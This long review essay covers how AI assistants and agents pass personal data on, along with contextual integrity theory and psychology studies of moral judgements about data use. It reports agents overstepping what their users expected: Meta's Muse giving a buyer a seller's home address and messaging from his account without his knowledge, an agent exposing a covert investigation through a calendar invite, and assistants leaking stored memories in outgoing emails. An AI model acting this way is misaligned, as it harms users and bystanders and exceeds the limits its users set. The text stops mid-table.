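# Which AI data flows users experience as moral violations, and what that implies for assistant design

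## How assistants move personal data, and what counts as a violation

An AI assistant is software that takes a request in ordinary language and answers it or carries it out. Some assistants run on smart speakers and others in chat windows. Agentic assistants, a newer kind, use their owner's email, calendar and browser to complete tasks. Recommender systems, which pick the next song or product, are similar because they use records of what a person did before. None of these systems can do much without personal information, and most pass some of it on. Each transfer is an information flow, in which a certain type of information about someone moves from a sender to a recipient under some condition.

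Users take many of these flows for granted, find others unsettling, and regard a few as wrong in the way that reading someone's diary is wrong. Sorting flows into these groups requires knowing who receives what, which isn't always obvious, even for a question about the weather.

### A question to a smart speaker

The worked example in Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) is a person who asks an Echo speaker for the weather in Menlo Park. Before the question, the microphone is on, but the software on the device only compares incoming sound with the pattern of its wake word, "Alexa", and keeps overwriting the short stretch of audio it holds. When the pattern matches, a light turns blue and the speaker streams sound to Amazon's servers, beginning a fraction of a second before the wake word. Software there checks for the wake word again and stops processing if it finds none.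 (A voice on television can trip the first check, which is one way accidental recordings begin.)

Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. A second program turns the text into an "intent", in this case a request for the weather at a particular place and time. Amazon sends the intent to a "skill", roughly an app for Alexa, which looks up the forecast and returns a sentence for the speaker to play. Amazon keeps a transcript, data about the intent, and the text of the reply.

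Who receives the information in an Alexa request depends partly on who wrote the skill that handles it. For Amazon's own built-in skills, *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) assumes that the information goes no further than Amazon. Outside developers had written at least 47,000 more skills by then, and those may also send some of the information to the developer. According to Amazon's guide to building skills, the data sent to the developer's server includes the name of the intent, the filled-in details and a user ID. Amazon withholds the voice recording. It also gives each skill a different ID for the same customer, so two developers could not match customers by ID alone. A request to switch on a lamp also involves the lamp maker's servers, as *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019) explains.

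Some recipients are easy to forget. Amazon employs people to review some Alexa interactions to help train its models ("an extremely small sample", according to its *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*). Anyone with the account password can also play the recordings back. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* that this may be a child, a grandchild or whoever helped set up the device.

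*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) analysed the network traffic of 450 skills. Of these, 446 contacted Amazon, 31 contacted third parties and only two contacted a domain belonging to the skill's own maker. These counts may understate how much data reaches companies other than Amazon. Amazon interprets each request before sharing it with the skill, and if it shares the request from its own servers, that transfer does not appear in the speaker's traffic.

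Alexa can send personal data more widely now than it could in 2018. On March 28, 2025, Amazon withdrew an option that had let some customers keep their voice recordings off its cloud (SecurityWeek, *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*). When a user does not name a skill, Amazon may now send the request to several skills and launch the one it considers best. With Alexa+, the newer version, it may also include material from earlier conversations. In an example from Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a user asks for a holiday playlist, and Amazon tells the music skill about earlier conversations on snorkeling gear and beach destinations. Amazon presumably chose this example because it is harmless, but someone who had talked to the speaker about a miscarriage or a debt would want to know how Amazon decides what is "relevant."

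### A request to an agent

An agentic assistant is a language model running in a loop with tools, which are connections to services that can search a mailbox, fill in a form or send a message. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to check in for a flight. The software around the model often runs on the traveller's own computer, while the model itself usually runs on the servers of the company that provides it. That company is then the first recipient of the traveller's data, because it gets the prompt and whatever the surrounding software adds to it. *PromptPET* (2026) contrasts this with a web browser, whose maker ordinarily doesn't learn what people do on a page, whereas people who use an agent have to tell the provider what they want done.

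The software may add assistant memory, which is information kept from earlier conversations. The agent then makes tool calls. It sends a date of birth and a rewards number to the airline, and the airline's reply may include a passport number. If the traveller then asks the agent to email the confirmation to a friend, the email company and the friend both receive it. The confirmation may contain the traveller's full name and passport number, which the airline already had. The traveller may never have thought about the passport number when asking the agent to send the confirmation.

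Assistants can leak personal details from memory in a similar way. In a proof of concept with Google's Gemini, *FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that 71% of the stored personal details it tested appeared at least once in emails the assistant sent to outsiders, though the user had not mentioned them in that conversation. These details included a home address, an immigration status and a medical emergency after a miscarriage.

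Connected apps can also receive personal data. When ChatGPT uses one, the app may get relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories if the user's settings permit, an IP address and an approximate location, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. The app's provider then handles this data under its own terms. Disconnecting the app stops future access through that connection but does not automatically delete the chats, files or memories already stored in ChatGPT.

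In late 2026 these connections give assistants access to much of people's personal data. Meta launched its agent Muse in September, and OpenAI followed with "dots". Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that OpenAI gives every dot a browser and a separate computer in the cloud, and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. For connected apps, OpenAI offers permission settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The computer scientist Ebrahim Bagheri told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history within a second (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*). An agent that reads an inbox also reads messages from friends and relatives. They are bystanders, people whose information an assistant takes in although they never chose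 to use it.

The same article describes Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a pickup and gave out his home address. Within a day, the buyer, a stranger, was outside Robb's house late at night, and Muse sent a message from Robb's account to say that he was there. Robb knew about none of this, but he had granted "always allow" permissions, and his pickup address was already on his Marketplace profile.

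### The five parts of a flow

Something clearly went wrong there, even though a home address is not a secret and a buyer who collects a keyboard needs one. Most research on this subject uses contextual integrity, a theory built for such cases. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it, argues that people share expectations, called information norms, about which data flows are appropriate in contexts such as medicine, friendship and work. A flow respects privacy when it fits the norms of its context. She rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or personal control over data.

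Judging a data flow definitively requires specifying five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal order).

When a woman tells her doctor that she has epilepsy, she is both sender and data subject, the doctor is the recipient, the information type is a diagnosis, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. Nobody objects to this, but if the doctor then calls her employer and passes on the diagnosis without asking her, most people would call it a betrayal, even though the information and the person it concerns are the same. Changing any single parameter of that phone call can change their judgment.

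| What changes | The flow is now | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The doctor tells a neurologist who will treat her | Appropriate |
| Sender | She tells her employer herself | Appropriate |
| Information type | The doctor tells the employer only that she is fit to work | Milder objection, perhaps none |
| Transmission principle | The doctor tells the employer because she asked for it in writing | Appropriate |
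| Data subject | The employer is also a patient, and the doctor tells him his own diagnosis | Appropriate |

These verdicts are common-sense judgments, not survey results, though researchers have asked large samples about similar flows. Changing one parameter sometimes changes another, because sender, recipient and data subject are social roles. In the last row, the diagnosis is the employer's own, so he takes part in the conversation as a patient, not as an employer. The verdict in the fourth row depends on the written request being voluntary. If the employer made it a condition of keeping her job, few people would still call the flow appropriate, even though the signature on the form would be the same.

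In Robb's case, four of the parameters look ordinary for a pickup sale: an agent acting for the seller, a buyer, the seller as data subject, and an address. The problem is the fifth, the transmission principle. Robb thought Muse would check with him before it accepted an offer or shared the address, but the setting he had chosen didn't require that. Much of the difficulty with agents arises because users have formally agreed to something they don't realize they agreed to. A theory based only on whether the data was sensitive would miss this.

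*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) applies the five parameters to agents that handle mail, calendars and notes, and describes three ways in which a flow can go wrong. The agent may send a protected fact, or more detail than the task needs. It may share information with too many people, for instance through a calendar entry, as when an agent in a pilot test scheduled a dismissal meeting and revealed a covert investigation to the person under investigation. Or it may leave the protected fact out but send enough for the recipient to infer it. This third kind doesn't quite fit the five parameters, because the type of information the agent sends differs from the type the recipient ends up with. Anyone analysing the flow therefore has to include what the recipient can infer, or they will approve messages that reveal the protected fact indirectly.

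A data flow that breaks a norm is suspect but not necessarily wrong, since Nissenbaum allows that a new flow may serve people better than the old norm did.

### Five reactions

People's feelings and actions in response to a data flow are separate from whether the flow fits a norm. People can react in at least five ways, and a study may measure one reaction while its readers draw conclusions about another.

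The mildest reaction is surprise at learning that information went somewhere unexpected. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), drawing on earlier research, reports that most users wrongly assume that what they tell a chatbot stays inside that one chat. These users will probably be surprised when the assistant brings up an illness they mentioned in a chat last month, but they may not mind, or may even be pleased.

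The next reaction is discomfort, which people often express by calling something creepy. They may feel it without having a view about who did what wrong, and it may fade as a device becomes familiar.

The third is a rating of "unacceptable" on a questionnaire. Researchers like acceptability ratings because they are easy to compare and to collect by the thousand. But a respondent can rate a data flow unacceptable because it is risky, bad value, or just annoying.

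A judgement of moral wrong is stronger. Psychologists call an attitude moralised when the person holding it sees the matter as one of right and wrong rather than taste or convenience. Someone with a moralised attitude to the doctor's phone call would presumably object on a stranger's behalf, and would keep objecting even if the employer responded kindly.

The last kind of response is action, such as filing a complaint, deleting an account or switching off a microphone. Outsiders can observe action, but it is a poor guide to motive. People stay with services they condemn when leaving is difficult, and they avoid services they have no moral objection to. For example, the cybersecurity expert interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* keeps agents away from his email, banking details and health records as a precaution, because someone could take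 advantage of the agents or the agents could exceed their instructions.

The five form a loose scale, in that each tends to require more of a person than the one before, but people can skip steps. Robb went from surprise to action. He said the episode "baffled" him and then largely disconnected Muse from his apps. In Grantham-Philips's account, he worries about what could have happened to someone more vulnerable, but he does not accuse Meta of a moral wrong, and he would consider turning Muse back on.

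A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. Cuadra and colleagues interviewed five older adults, who at first expressed little worry about their voice assistants. They also did not know who could access their data and had trouble telling built-in functions from outside apps. They raised more nuanced concerns when shown cards describing specific data flows. Five participants are too few to show how common this pattern is, but their responses suggest that people who seem unconcerned when asked about privacy in general may not know how their data moves.

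The question of which flows users experience as moral violations is about the fourth reaction. Acceptability ratings are indirect evidence of it. Surprise, discomfort and action are clues to it, useful mainly in combination.

A breach of the law is a separate matter, because it depends on statutes and on what regulators can show, and users may not have noticed anything. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in civil penalties, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon*. We can't tell from the penalty how many Alexa owners felt wronged. Users can also feel wronged without a legal breach. Robb had formally granted the permission that led a stranger to his door.

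The most direct evidence on the fourth reaction comes from psychology experiments that ask people for moral judgements, but there are too few of them. Vignette surveys, which describe short scenarios and vary one feature at a time, are far more common but mostly collect acceptability ratings. Interviews record surprise and discomfort in people's own words, but from small groups. Complaints record action, but only by people angry enough to write. Experiments in which people let an agent share information on their behalf show what they permit when they have something to gain. Traffic measurements and tests of AI models record what a system sent and to whom, but no human reactions, so someone still has to decide which norm to judge the data flow by.

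## When breaking a privacy norm is morally wrong

Information norms reflect what people expect, and people have sometimes expected bad things. Doctors in many countries used to tell a family about a cancer diagnosis and keep it from the patient, and few people objected. So a data flow that breaks a custom isn't necessarily wrong. Nissenbaum's theory has a second stage, in which she compares the new flow with the old one on moral grounds.

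### Nissenbaum's two stages

The theory began with a puzzle about surveillance in public. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) discusses shopper cards, closed-circuit cameras and biometrics, which often collect information that people have not hidden. If privacy protects only secrets and private places, it is hard to explain on what grounds a person filmed in the street could object.

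Nissenbaum answers that norms about information apply everywhere, including the street. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that her 2004 article has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what information belongs in a context, so a patient tells a doctor about an illness but not about a salary. Norms of distribution determine who may pass that information on to whom. Nissenbaum took the idea of separate spheres from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. He argued that money, public office and medical care should each have their own rules of distribution, and that using success in one sphere to take over another is a kind of tyranny. An employer who uses control over wages to obtain medical records does something similar with information.

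In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum describes each privacy norm by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the information type and the transmission principle. If a new practice changes any of these, she calls it a prima facie violation, meaning that it is presumed wrong. Defenders can overturn this presumption by showing that the new practice is morally better than the one it replaces.

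She favors custom by default because old practices often serve several purposes at once. Her example is voting, where the established methods keep ballots secret, protect voters from coercion and produce an accurate count. An engineer who introduces a faster machine could easily undermine one of these purposes without noticing.

In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) divides the moral comparison into three layers. The first is the interests of the people affected, including what they gain, what they risk, and whether anyone gains power over anyone else. The second is general moral and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and democracy. A flow can do more good than harm and still fail at this layer if one group gets the benefits and another bears the harm. The third is the purposes and values of the context itself, which in health care include curing disease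 and relieving pain, along with patient autonomy and equal access.

The last layer distinguishes Nissenbaum's theory from many others. Freedom and safety often conflict, and she thinks the purpose of a context can help decide which should take priority. That purpose also explains why some privacy rules don't exist only for the person they protect. A secret ballot protects voters from intimidation and helps elections reflect what citizens want. The second benefit is a reason to stop people from selling proof of their vote, even if they want to.

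### Two departures from medical confidentiality

In many places, the law requires doctors to report certain infectious diseases to public health officials. Compared with strict confidentiality, this reporting is a prima facie violation because it adds a recipient and replaces the patient's permission with a legal duty.

The patient risks embarrassment and perhaps an awkward phone call, while people the patient may have infected get a chance of early treatment. Fairness is a concern because the burden falls on the sick, and a leaked list could expose them to discrimination. A rule that covers only serious diseases and gives names only to officials who must keep them confidential reduces this concern. Reporting is easiest to justify on the last layer, the purposes of health care, because these include preventing disease.

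In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum accepts disease reporting because it supports the values of health care, not because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. Weighing interests might also allow a doctor to give the police a diagnosis that helps solve a burglary, but solving burglaries isn't a purpose of medicine. But reporting would lose this justification if it scared so many people away from testing that it spread disease.

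Sophia Wushanley described a similar case differently at the June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*, 2026). In her account, privacy is often a barrier to sharing information, and other goods, such as public safety, can justify losing some of it. She and Nissenbaum could support the same law and still disagree about whether the patient has lost anything. If the patient has lost something, officials might owe them some care or explanation in return, which is harder to argue if the flow was simply appropriate.

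By contrast, breaking a privacy norm is wrong in an example from Nissenbaum (2011), *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, in which doctors sell patient information to a marketing company. The doctors get money and the company gets customers, while patients, who may not know about the sale, risk exposure. This is unfair, and it denies patients a decision about their own bodies. It also damages medicine, because patients who expect their doctor to sell what they say have a reason to hide symptoms or avoid care. If they are infectious, that harms other people too.

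If the doctors shared the proceeds with their patients, the balance of interests would improve and the sale might be less unfair, but patients would still have a reason to keep quiet. The purposes of the context would therefore still count against the sale.

### Objections

Nissenbaum admits that the first stage alone is "inherently conservative" because it flags every departure from custom, good or bad. She offers the second stage as her answer, and points out that many new flows have replaced poor arrangements that survived only because older technology was limited.

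This answers the charge that the theory forbids change. It answers Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte less well. They argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the privacy concerns of vulnerable people. Nissenbaum's procedure starts with a new practice, so an old norm that harms someone, such as the custom of hiding a diagnosis from the patient, is reviewed only when somebody proposes an alternative. Anyone can propose one, and the comparison then works as usual, but the people whom a norm harms often have difficulty getting others to listen.

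Another problem is that people in the same context can disagree about what that context is. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) imagines a neutral judge applying the theory in lawsuits between companies and consumers. Nissenbaum compares a search engine to a library, which would make search histories strictly confidential. Diamantis suggests that Google would probably describe its users as consumers of its service or as a product for advertisers, and that advertisers and website owners would have their own descriptions. He sees nothing in the theory that gives the judge a reason to prefer the user's description.

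Nissenbaum has an answer to Google. If a company's business model defines the context, the company can justify any flow by choosing a suitable model, and "respect for context" means nothing. She instead identifies the context by what people use the service for and how the company presents itself to the public. A firm that calls its website a bank or a medical center invites people to judge it as one. Charging money or showing advertisements does not turn a service into a marketplace, since we still expect a private hospital to behave like a hospital.

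That seems right about companies that define their context by their revenue, but it doesn't help much when two people sincerely describe a service differently, or agree on the description and weigh the values differently. Diamantis points out that Nissenbaum doesn't rank the values. He suggests that the theory may have no clear-cut violations, because security, for instance, might favor public access to secret diaries. This is exaggerated, as it is hard to imagine a serious case for letting the public read everyone's diary.

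Still, his worry about courts applies here to some extent. Philosophers can leave a hard case open, but a company writing an assistant's specification has to choose one answer, and it is also an interested party.

A theory that bases privacy norms on custom has trouble with new technology, because there may be no custom yet. Nissenbaum first looks for an older activity with the same function, so online banking should follow the rules of banking, extended to new by-products such as IP addresses. Where nothing similar exists, she derives a norm from the activity's purposes. For example, a politician's website that lets citizens reply is meant for frank political discussion. That discussion suffers if visitors expect the campaign to monitor them or sell data about their views, so the campaign shouldn't collect whatever it can.

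This method is hard to apply to assistants because one chat window serves many activities. A person may ask about a rash, a divorce and a spreadsheet in the same afternoon. In 2011 Nissenbaum advised large online companies to divide their data by social context, not by corporate ownership. For assistant memory, that would mean keeping information about the rash separate from the spreadsheet work unless there was a good reason to connect them. But someone still has to decide where one context ends and another begins, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the relevant contexts and norms may be difficult to identify in advance. The textbook *Bit by Bit* makes the same point about research on people's data and adds that norms are very hard to measure.

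Privacy norms apply to meaningful types of information, such as a diagnosis or a grade. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) concedes that mouse clicks and bare coordinates seem to have no meaning of their own. Raw signals like these can therefore fall outside these norms altogether.

The last objection is that the theory has few tools for undoing a practice once habit has made it normal. Diamantis argues that this can happen when companies defeat a consumer lawsuit, and that when they lose, they regroup and bring the practice back in a modified form. Some evidence suggests that people go along with practices they have not endorsed. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high school students about school software and told the 2026 symposium that most were generally comfortable with the collection of academic data. But the students often had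 no choice about using the software, so some of this acceptance may have been compliance.

Nissenbaum can reply that she never treated all expectations as legitimate. In her account, the right to privacy rests on expectations that come partly from habit and partly from confidence that data flows support the principles of social life, and resignation doesn't provide that confidence.

That reply leaves one part of the objection unanswered. Once a bad practice has become the custom, it is presumed legitimate, and whoever wants to end it bears the burden of proof. High acceptability ratings for an old practice are therefore weak evidence that it is legitimate.

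Companies can also speed up this process. At the symposium, Noah Apthorpe used the term "context gaming" for shaping users' expectations, for instance through manipulative design, until a questionable flow looks acceptable. He proposed adding the test of data minimization from European law, under which an organization may use only the data it needs for its stated purpose. Shaping users' expectations doesn't help a company pass this test, because it doesn't change what data a task requires. Companies could still get around the test by stating their purposes broadly, but they would have to do that in addition to shaping expectations.

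### Privacy as control and privacy as a shared boundary

The most familiar rival theory defines privacy as control. Shmatikov's course slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quote Charles Fried's definition, "the control we have over information about ourselves". On this view, a flow is a violation when it happens without the data subject's permission. Nissenbaum replies that control is only one transmission principle among many, and sometimes the wrong one. For example, taxpayers don't choose whether the tax office learns their income.

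She also doubts that permission is enough to make a data flow acceptable online. A privacy notice that describes every flow is too long to understand, and a short one leaves out the details that matter. Patients consent to surgery they barely understand, but they rely on medical training, licensing and professional codes. Most online agreements have no comparable safeguards. Cuadra and colleagues concluded that the older adults they interviewed understood their voice assistants too poorly to give proper consent.

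Communication privacy management, a theory by the communication scholar Sandra Petronio, holds that people feel they own their private information and make rules about who may know it. When they tell someone, that person becomes a co-owner, and the two have to coordinate who else may find out. Petronio calls a failure of this coordination "boundary turbulence," as when a friend repeats a secret because neither person had said it was secret. The theory explains well why someone feels betrayed, but it mainly describes behavior, so it is less useful for judging whether the feeling is justified.

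The three theories lead to different conclusions when someone has formally agreed to a flow that doesn't belong in its context. Suppose a man accepts terms that let a company share his chats with "partners". He later asks its assistant for help with his gambling debts, and the company sells that chat to a mortgage lender. Nissenbaum describes an acceptable flow to the same kind of recipient, in which a mortgage applicant signs a waiver so that the bank can get a credit report. Both men formally agreed, but lenders and borrowers have an established practice of using credit reports, while no such practice exists for confessions to an assistant. If such sales became known, people in debt would have a reason not to ask for help.

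| Flow | Control | Communication privacy management | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor reports an infection although the patient objects | Violation, though perhaps a justified one | Turbulence if the patient didn't know about the duty to report | Appropriate |
| A company sells the chat about gambling debts under terms the man accepted | No violation if accepting the terms counts as consent | Turbulence, because he never settled with the company that lenders could know | Violation |

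A defender of the control theory of privacy can say that clicking "accept" isn't real consent, and so reach the same verdict on the chat as Nissenbaum. But by that standard, very little of what people agree to online counts as consent, and the theory implies that harmless flows are wrong along with the sale.

### Channel, recipient or actor

All of this assumes that we can name the sender and the recipient, which is harder with an assistant. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to tell her manager that she will be away on Thursday. Her calendar, which the assistant can read, shows an appointment at a fertility clinic.

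If we treat the assistant as a channel, like a telephone line, the woman is the sender and her manager is the recipient. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) takes this approach in its instructions for creating test cases, where the assistant sends information on behalf of the user. The advantage is that the ordinary norms between employees and managers apply directly. But this approach leaves out the company that runs the assistant. And if the assistant adds the reason for her absence, it counts the woman as the sender of a disclosure she didn't choose to make.

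If we treat the assistant as a recipient, we again have to consider the company that runs it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) takes this approach to AI companies that report users to the authorities. It evaluates the conversation and any subsequent detection, review, referral and later use as separate flows. The user is usually both sender and data subject in the conversation, but anyone the user writes about is a data subject too. So the woman's calendar entry has already reached the company before her manager hears anything, and we can ask whether the company may keep it or show it to a reviewer. This analysis still doesn't tell us what the assistant should write to the manager.

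It helps to treat the assistant as having duties, somewhat like a human secretary. A good secretary would say that her employer is away on Thursday without mentioning the clinic, even if nobody had told her to leave it out. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes a prompt that similarly requires an agent to work out who will read a message, which norms apply to that reader, and what to leave out. If we treat an assistant this way, it can handle information wrongly even when its user has granted every permission, and it can also have duties to bystanders who never gave permission.

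But software can't answer for a breach of duty the way a secretary can. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, participants in a panel discussion with Nissenbaum at the 2026 symposium worried that the word "agent" can obscure who is acting and whose interests the system serves, and mask corporate control. It therefore seems best to assign the duties to the assistant's role and hold the company that built it responsible for fulfilling them. The comparison also covers only part of what an assistant does, since a human secretary doesn't normally send the whole calendar to an outside firm.

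How we classify an agent's role affects how we judge what happened to Matt Robb, whose agent Muse gave his home address to a buyer. If Muse was a channel, Robb told a buyer where to collect a keyboard, and nothing looks wrong. If Muse was a recipient, the main question is what Meta may do with his address, which isn't what upset him. His complaint makes most sense if Muse had a duty to check with him first. A single request contains several flows, so different readings can suit different purposes, but an analysis that uses only the channel reading would miss Robb's complaint.

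### Contextual integrity in AI research

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* reports that researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for agents, and argues that new theory is needed because agents themselves help shape norms. If millions of assistants routinely told managers why an employee was absent, managers might come to expect it, and an employee who kept the reason private might start to look evasive.

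Participants at the symposium were more optimistic about the theory, as would be expected of people who work with it. The symposium's report concludes that AI makes contextual boundaries harder to maintain but doesn't necessarily create entirely new problems. But participants questioned whether consent, regulation and even contextual integrity are sufficient. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi argued that time should matter, because an AI system's prediction about someone's distant future differs from an inference about their present. None of the theory's five parameters directly captures this difference.

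Another presentation discussed a model trained on sleep data that could support diagnosis but might later inform insurance decisions. The people who supplied the data could hardly have judged the insurance use in advance. Researchers studying young people's use of ChatGPT described cases from Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia where people shared accounts because of cost and practical needs, which exposed their sensitive questions to one another. The researchers called these "impossible choices" because the alternative may be no access at all.

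Other critics think that the problem lies in how AI researchers use the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, argue that much of this work borrows the name without the substance, which they call "CI-washing". Their test is whether a study respects four basic tenets:

- Privacy is the appropriate flow of information, not secrecy.
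- A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its context.
- Describing a flow or a norm takes all five parameters.
- The norms themselves are open to ethical evaluation.

A study that only checks whether a model withholds "sensitive" facts fails the first tenet, because it counts withholding as success even when a doctor needs the information. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticize experimental methods, because language models can change their answers when a researcher rewords a question or reorders the options. A result from one wording may therefore be weak evidence of whether the model recognizes a norm.

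The fourth tenet is easy to neglect. In a review that Diamantis quotes, Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum report that none of the computer science papers they examined based its technical contribution on the moral side of the theory.

The instructions in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cover all five parameters, but they have a language model generate what information is "allowed", which can conflict with the second tenet. Unless people check these answers, a high score shows only that an assistant matched another model's prediction of the norm, not that the norm exists.

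The prompt in *Capable but Careless* has a different gap. It explicitly covers the reader, the norms and the items to share, but not the data subject or the transmission principle. An agent following it could have sent out Robb's address just as Muse did, especially since the prompt also includes an instruction not to ask the user for clarification.

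## Psychology experiments on moral judgements of data use

Few experiments on personal data measure moral judgements directly. Of those that do, some measure how morally acceptable people find a practice. Others measure moral conviction, meaning how much people see their view of the practice as a matter of right and wrong.

People can have a strong moral conviction about a data use and still find it acceptable. For example, a man may support police cameras because he thinks the state has a duty to protect victims. People who experience a data flow as a moral violation both object to it and see their objection as a moral one, so a study that measures only acceptability or only conviction misses part of that experience.

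### Security, benefits and sharing

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Self-interest and data protection drive the adoption and moral acceptability*, asked 979 Americans about "big data technologies", systems that collect and process personal data on a large scale. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare options with different features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The technologies covered six domains: criminal investigations, crime prevention, healthcare, banking, employment, and "citizen scores", which a government uses to rate people's trustworthiness.

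Each participant read about two technologies and compared 12 pairs of versions for each one. The versions differed in who else would get the data, whether the outcome was good for the participant, and whether the operator encrypted the data and stored it securely. For each pair, participants chose one version or neither, and rated how morally acceptable both were from 0 to 100.

A favourable outcome raised the probability that people chose a version by 32 percentage points, and secure storage raised it by 31. Sharing the data with a third party lowered it by about 10. In the moral ratings, secure storage had the largest effect in five of the six domains. In the sixth, healthcare, the outcome mattered most, but a favourable outcome there meant a better chance of saving patients' lives, while in banking it meant a better chance of a discount.

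In criminal investigations and employment, personal benefit mattered about as much as security when people chose between versions, but less when they judged the versions morally. People may therefore adopt a product for its benefits without thinking any better of how it treats their data.

The small effect of sharing doesn't necessarily contradict contextual integrity, even though the recipient is one of the theory's five parameters. Insecure storage also affects who gets the data, because thieves can steal it. Some of the third parties were fairly benign, such as academic researchers. Sharing lowered moral ratings most in banking, where the bank might pass data to the government or to other private companies. So the recipient seems to matter more in some contexts than in others, as the theory would predict.

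The experiment also tested whether people prefer what already exists. Some participants read that the technology was brand new, and others that it had been in use for a few years. Only citizen scores got better moral ratings when described as already in use. This is weak evidence against the worry that habit makes bad practices look legitimate, since reading that a technology has been around for years is very different from living with it.

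Kodapanakkal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether participants saw these technologies as a moral issue. Participants who saw no moral issue still had to give a number, so a rating of 30 could mean "wrong" or just "a bad idea".

### Who moralises data use

The same researchers addressed this gap in *Moral relevance varies due to inter-individual and intra-individual differences* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022). They gave neutral descriptions of technologies from the six domains to three samples of 376, 621 and 589 people. The last sample included people from 50 countries because the researchers forgot to restrict the survey to Americans. For each technology, participants rated from 1 to 7 how closely their position was connected to their "core moral beliefs and convictions" and to their beliefs about "fundamental right or wrong".

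Average scores for the technologies ranged from 3.9 to 5.6, but for every technology some people gave the lowest possible answers and others the highest. The researchers then worked out where this variation came from. If everyone agreed that citizen scores are a moral issue and bank discounts are not, most of the variation would come from differences between technologies. If some people moralise everything and others nothing, most would come from differences between people. Variation could also arise because different people moralise different technologies.

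| Sample | Between people | Between technologies | Each person's own pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 376 people | 34% | 6% | 41% |
| United States, 621 people | 29% | 10% | 50% |
| 50 countries, 589 people | 24% | 2% | 56% |

The model could not assign the remaining variation to any of these sources. People evidently agree very little about which technologies raise moral questions, so we shouldn't expect to find a list of data uses that everyone moralises.

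Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from this. All six technologies process personal data on a large scale, and a more varied set might have produced more agreement. The study also compared whole technologies, each of which involves many data flows. People who disagree about whether bank monitoring is a moral issue might still agree that a bank shouldn't sell a customer's spending history to her employer.

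Some people generally moralised more than others, and sensitivity to injustice was the best predictor of this. In both of the larger samples, people who get upset when someone is undeservingly worse off than others had stronger moral convictions about these technologies, even after the researchers accounted for all the other traits they measured. Concern about privacy predicted moral conviction on its own, but neither it nor any of the broad personality traits did in this fuller analysis.

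The questionnaires may explain why privacy concern predicted moralisation of data use less well than a sense of justice did. The privacy scale covers worries about dangers to oneself, such as online identity theft, while the justice scale covers unfairness to others. People who moralise data use may be thinking mainly about what it does to other people. However, the result doesn't show that privacy concern is irrelevant, because some of the predictors overlapped heavily, which makes their separate contributions hard to estimate.

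The researchers also found that the same person had stronger moral convictions about technologies they considered riskier, and about those they connected with unfairness, interference in people's lives or violations of decency. Feeling "creeped out" correlated with moral conviction but did not predict it once the analysis included the other reactions. This supports treating discomfort and moral condemnation as separate reactions.

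Together, these perceptions and emotions explained only 18% of the variation in people's own patterns of moral judgement in the American sample, and 6% in the international one. Nobody can yet predict with much accuracy which data uses a particular person will moralise.

### Moral and practical arguments

Moral conviction also depends on what people have just read. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022), the same team reports three experiments with Americans. The first, with 2,151 participants, was about a crime surveillance technology. The other two, with 1,590 and 1,015 participants, were about a hiring algorithm.

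Some participants read a moral argument that the technology was harmful, unfair or a violation of liberty. Others read a practical argument that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read only a neutral description. In the first two experiments, participants had also given their views a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how those views changed.

The moral and practical arguments turned people against the technologies to a similar degree, but they had opposite effects on moral conviction. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference from the control group divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

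| Experiment | Effect of moral argument on conviction | Effect of practical argument on conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance, 2,151 people | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (liberty) | −0.10 |
| Hiring algorithm, 1,590 people | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| Hiring algorithm, 1,015 people | +0.55 | −0.20 |

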